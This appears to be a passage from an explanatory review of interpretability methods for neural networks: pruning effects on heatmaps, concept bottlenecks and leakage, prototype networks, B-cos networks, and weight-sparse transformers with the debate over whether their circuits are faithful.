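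Heatmaps are more sensitive to compression. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared networks before and after compression, using only pictures that the network classified correctly. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's maps by their gradients and adds them up. They then checked how often the hottest point lay inside a hand-drawn outline of the object.

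| Network | Parameters | Hottest point on the object |
|---|---|---|
| original | 15.2 million | 80.2% |
| after structured pruning | 3.3 million | 75.3% |
| after unstructured pruning | 0.5 million | 75.4% |
| small network trained to imitate the original | 0.3 million | 67.3% |

A compressed network can therefore give the same answer for apparently different reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that lack of space forces it to rely on shortcuts. To prevent this, they added a penalty during retraining for any difference between the compressed network's heatmaps and the original's. This raised the figure for the small imitating network to 79.1%. The penalty makes the heatmaps look similar, but that doesn't guarantee that the two networks reach their answers in the same way.

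In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16 to between a half and a thirty-second of their weights, retrained the network each time, and made Grad-CAM heatmaps for pictures from ten classes. Online workers completed 7,500 different tasks, with five people answering each one, for a total of 37,500 answers.

In one experiment, the workers rated which of two heatmaps was more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to 2. No average preference was larger than 0.03. Agreement between workers was 0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer any of the networks.

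In another experiment, the workers' task had a correct answer. They had to name the object in each picture after seeing only the 10% of the picture that the heatmap marked as most important.

| Weights left in the convolutional layers | Workers who named the object |
|---|---|
| all | 85.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.4% |
| 1/4 | 82.1% |
| 1/8 | 81.2% |
| 1/32 | 81.3% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning is a "sweet spot" that makes a network more explainable. But removing half the weights led to only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500. A safer conclusion is that mild pruning did no harm and heavier pruning made the objects harder to recognise. The effect also varied by class. With a quarter of the weights left, success on parachutes fell from 88.0% to 71.2%, while success on dogs rose from 90.0% to 95.6%.

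Recognising the object is also different from understanding the network. For one picture of a chainsaw, several of the networks focused on the person's posture and a tree. Workers could hardly guess "chainsaw" from such a heatmap, but it may still have shown accurately what the network used.

### Classes and pictures that pruning harms

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2020), in *What Does a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?*, looked for losses that average accuracy conceals. They trained 30 networks at each of six pruning levels, from none to 90%, so that they could separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. For each class, they calculated

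(change in accuracy on the class) − (change in overall accuracy)

If pruning harmed all classes equally, each class would change by about the average amount. Instead, a small subset of classes changed significantly more or less than the average. More of them did better than expected than did worse, but the losses were larger than the gains. Some of these differences may be false alarms, because testing 1,000 classes at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 50 by chance.

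Hooker and colleagues also identified the individual pictures for which the most common answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones. In ImageNet, many of these pictures were hard to classify even without pruning, and unpruned networks did worse on them than on other pictures. In a study with 85 people, participants judged that over half had a wrong label or showed several objects, so a changed answer on these pictures is not always worse.

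The results for photographs of faces are more worrying. The networks had to decide whether a person was blond, and only 62 of the 19,962 test pictures showed blond older men. This group was overrepresented among the pictures on which pruning changed the network's answer. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree, since there are few enough to check by hand.

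## Architectures built to show what drove a decision

Pruning a trained network does little to make its decisions easier to explain. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found something similar for a vision transformer, whose pruned circuits had far fewer weights but just as many nodes. Several groups have instead built constraints into the network so that anyone can see what drove an answer. The designs differ in which part of the computation they make readable.

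### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model decides in two steps. An encoder g turns the picture x into scores for named concepts, such as "whiskers" or "wheels", and a second network f, the head, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

answer = f(g(x))

The training pictures therefore need labels for the concepts as well as the answers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on 11,788 photographs of birds and on 36,369 knee x-rays, which were graded for arthritis using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The design's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks on both tasks.

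Suppose the head computes a cat score

s = 2·whiskers + fur − 3·wheels

and answers "cat" when s is above 1.5. On a blurred picture of a cat, the encoder outputs 0.2 for whiskers, 0.9 for fur and 0 for wheels, so s is 1.3 and the answer is wrong. Someone who can see the whiskers can set that score to 1, which raises s to 2.9 and corrects the answer. Researchers call this an intervention. It is also a kind of ablation test, because it shows whether the answer depends on a concept in the way an expert would expect.

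The encoder is still as opaque as any other network. It could contain two copies of a whisker detector, like a and b, and the concept scores would not show it. The concepts can also be redundant. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of "black" and "dark colour". Setting one of those scores to zero may leave the decision unchanged if the head can use the other.

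### Information that leaks through the concepts

A more serious problem is that a concept score can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, and "whiskers" is its only concept. Both animals have whiskers, so the true value is always 1 and can't distinguish them. But the encoder could output 0.95 for cats and 0.75 for dogs. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept predictions look perfect, and the head can separate the animals with a cut-off of 0.85. Correcting a dog's score from 0.75 to 1 would then change the model's answer to "cat".

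Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this leakage using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

In the example, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

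Training the encoder and the head together encourages leakage. Joint training minimises

λ·(concept error) + (task error)

so when λ is small, the encoder can distort the concepts to improve the answer. Parisini and colleagues tried this on a task where the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Training the encoder first is not enough to prevent this, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A "hard" bottleneck does prevent it, by training the head separately on the true concepts and rounding every predicted score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it.

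Leakage is hard to detect because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that all the bird photographs of one species in the training set have the same concept labels. An encoder could therefore take a different shortcut, recognising the species first and inferring "red wings" from it, which would reverse the order of reasoning that the explanation implies.

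A hard bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. In Espinosa Zarlenga's tests on birds, missing concepts harmed the models that limited leakage more than the others. Since real lists are rarely complete, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is "benign", as long as correcting the concepts still improves the answer. Models can learn to meet this condition if training also minimises the task error with every concept set to its true value.

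This is a good argument for accepting leakage in a model that people only need to correct, but it is less convincing if they want to know what drove a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. But a hard bottleneck's answer depends only on the listed concepts, so they do explain it, even when it is wrong. The difference matters in medicine. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies and whose score for tumour grade also encodes signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor's correction to the grade could then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

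Concept embedding models use a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. This improves accuracy, but according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), it also tends to increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the extra information about the answer in one trained model of each type, and found 0.098 for the embedding model and 0.052 for the standard one. A third type, ECBM, scored 0.002 but predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that the concepts drove the answer.

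### Networks that compare parts of pictures

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network that needs no concept labels. Their ProtoPNet compares parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describe the steps:

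1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. The network calculates the squared distance between each of the 49 lists and each prototype, which is a list of the same length.
3. It turns the distances into a similarity score for each prototype, which is high if some part of the picture is close to it.
4. For each class, it multiplies the similarity scores by learned weights and adds them up.

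The table gives an invented example for a picture of a cat.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "lorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat's ear | 3.2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| cat's whiskers | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| lorry's wheel | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1 |

The cat score is 3.2 + 2.5 − 0.2 = 5.5, and the lorry score is −2.45. Because the last step is addition, the explanation correctly predicts what happens if we remove a prototype. Without the ear, the cat score drops by exactly 3.2, to 2.3, and the lorry score rises to −0.85. The answer is still "cat", as it would be if we removed only the whiskers, so the network has some redundancy, and the prototypes' labels show where it is.

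Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to that of the same network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined matched some of the best networks of the time. The weakness is that people may see no resemblance between two parts the network scores as similar, because it compares lists of numbers from its own hidden layers. Even when people do see a resemblance, the score does not show whether colour or shape made the parts similar, as *This looks like what?* (2025) points out. Someone who sees two pointed ears side by side may assume that their shape mattered when the network was matching their orange fur.

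Locating the part is also unreliable. The network enlarges a 7 × 7 map to cover a picture 224 pixels wide, so each position corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, although the values there can depend on pixels outside it. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows examples in which ProtoPNet, built on a vision transformer, mostly highlighted the background. A later version highlighted the object instead, but many of its prototypes matched the same part.

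Prototypes can also be polysemantic. In a test on artificial birds, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) began with a prototype that mixed different parts and split it into one for a leg alone and one that still combined a leg with a red wing.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks make it possible to calculate exactly how much each pixel adds to a class score. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with

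output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where w · x is the weighted sum, w has length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights. When B is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. When B is larger, the output shrinks unless the inputs and weights point in nearly the same direction.

For example, let B be 2 and let the inputs be 3 and 4. A cat neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a weighted sum of 5. Its weights point in the same direction as the inputs, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. A lorry neuron with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8, and the network classifies the input as "cat". For these inputs, the lorry neuron gives the same output as an ordinary neuron with weights (0.6, 0). The two inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the cat neuron's output.

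Once the picture is given, every layer of a deep network reduces to a table of fixed weights in this way. Multiplying the tables together gives one linear map from the pixels to the class scores. *COMIX* (2025) describes this as the layers collapsing into a single operation. The same calculation can start from a hidden layer to give each neuron's contribution to the class scores. B-cos layers have no biases, so none of the score goes to constants, whereas some of it did when layer-wise relevance propagation was applied to the cat network.

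An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to a linear map for any one picture, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) explains that the map's weights generally do not line up with patterns in the picture. Training a B-cos network encourages them to line up. Each neuron reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its inputs, and the network reaches its highest score only when the neurons in every layer do this. The loss of accuracy seems to be small. Computer Vision News (2022) reported that networks converted to B-cos kept their original accuracy "for the most part".

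The contributions are exact, but they do not predict the effects of ablation. Setting the second input to zero reduces the cat neuron's weighted sum to 1.8 and its cosine to 0.6, so its output falls by 3.92 to 1.08, although the second input contributed only 3.2. The lorry neuron's output rises to 3, which changes the answer. The contributions don't predict these effects because the linear map holds only for the original inputs, and changing an input changes the map. The contributions also miss backups, since a neuron that is off for this picture contributes nothing, even if it would switch on after an ablation.

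### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further and removed most of the connections throughout the network. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

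A weight set to zero during training could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough, because Gao and colleagues still computed gradients for all the weights. They also left each neuron at least four nonzero weights to reduce the risk that it would stop working. At many points in the model, they set all but the largest quarter of activations to zero.

Unlike an ordinary network, a weight-sparse network can use only a fixed number of its possible connections, so a second copy of a neuron leaves fewer for everything else. This limit should discourage redundancy as well as make the network easier to trace.

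Gao and colleagues tested this result on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, a probability of about 86% for the right continuation, while everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

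One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. It has 9 connections and 12 nodes, which include neurons and the channels that carry information between layers.

1. One neuron in the first MLP block is positive on any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal from it.
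4. A positive value raises the score for a double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

The attention head also depends on a signal from the last token that is the same for every prompt, much like neuron c. Replacing this signal with a constant raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a flat list or a nested one. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, while a flat list with one in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, as do ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted an error on inputs that were not used to find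 the circuit, which is strong evidence for it.

But sparse training did not remove all the redundancy. In the bracket circuit, one attention layer calculates the depth of the list, and the next layer largely repeats the calculation. Gao and colleagues removed the second layer from their description and strengthened the first to compensate, so their diagram is simpler than the model. Some concepts were also still spread over several nodes, particularly in harder tasks.

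The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly due to hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units that can skip scattered zeros perform about 60 trillion. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights constant also worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this limit and the computing power required as unsolved.

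### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits, though less clearly on one of the three tasks. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. The search can evidently construct a behaviour that the full model does not have.

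The search can also find the wrong rule for a real behaviour. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", which refers to the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second name" gave the same answers. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender pairs, so they must have used the second rule.

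Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Like the pathways that Khakzar and colleagues criticised, these circuits come from a search that selects for the right output, regardless of what the remaining nodes originally did. Some nodes even responded to different things after pruning. Drori set the other nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would give more faithful circuits but require about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. So the factor of 16 may partly reflect how easily the search can find shortcuts in each model. The bracket circuit is better supported because Gao and colleagues tested a prediction drawn from it on the full model.

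Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if keeping the weight active only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, keeping it active only elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

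About 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably, as did 10% in a sparse model that Drori trained, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual connections easier to understand, although most connections in the sparse models still had no short description that worked. The test also can't detect weights that do the same job, since it removes only one at a time.

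Finding a small group of neurons that drives a narrow task may not require sparse training. Arora and colleagues found that 100 to 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement in an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. But each of those neurons has thousands of connections, while the whole quotation-mark circuit has only 9, few enough to show in one diagram.

An explanation of a sparse model may not apply to an ordinary one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then compared the attention patterns of the two versions on 300 passages of web text. The patterns overlapped by only about 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads matched at random. The extra training seems to have reorganised the computation, not just removed unimportant connections.

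Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and ordinary models with "bridges", which translate activations from one to the other. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, an ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon. These results are promising, but they cover only two signals in a four-layer model.

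### InceptionV1 with later improvements

It may be possible to make neurons readable without designing a network for that purpose. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers studied many of the first circuits but found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same and added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable.

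Cammarata thinks better tools for studying neurons explain some of the difference, because weak tools made the original network look worse than it was. But the original design still produced messy late layers when Cammarata retrained it, so better tools can't explain all of the difference. Unlike the other designs, the modified one should not reduce accuracy, since its changes were meant to improve learning.

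Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition here, the small networks should instead have combined unrelated things in the same neuron.

The 99% figure describes only what the neurons respond to. In a large version, a picture of a sports car may activate several of the car neurons. Finding out how many the network needs would still require ablating them in groups.
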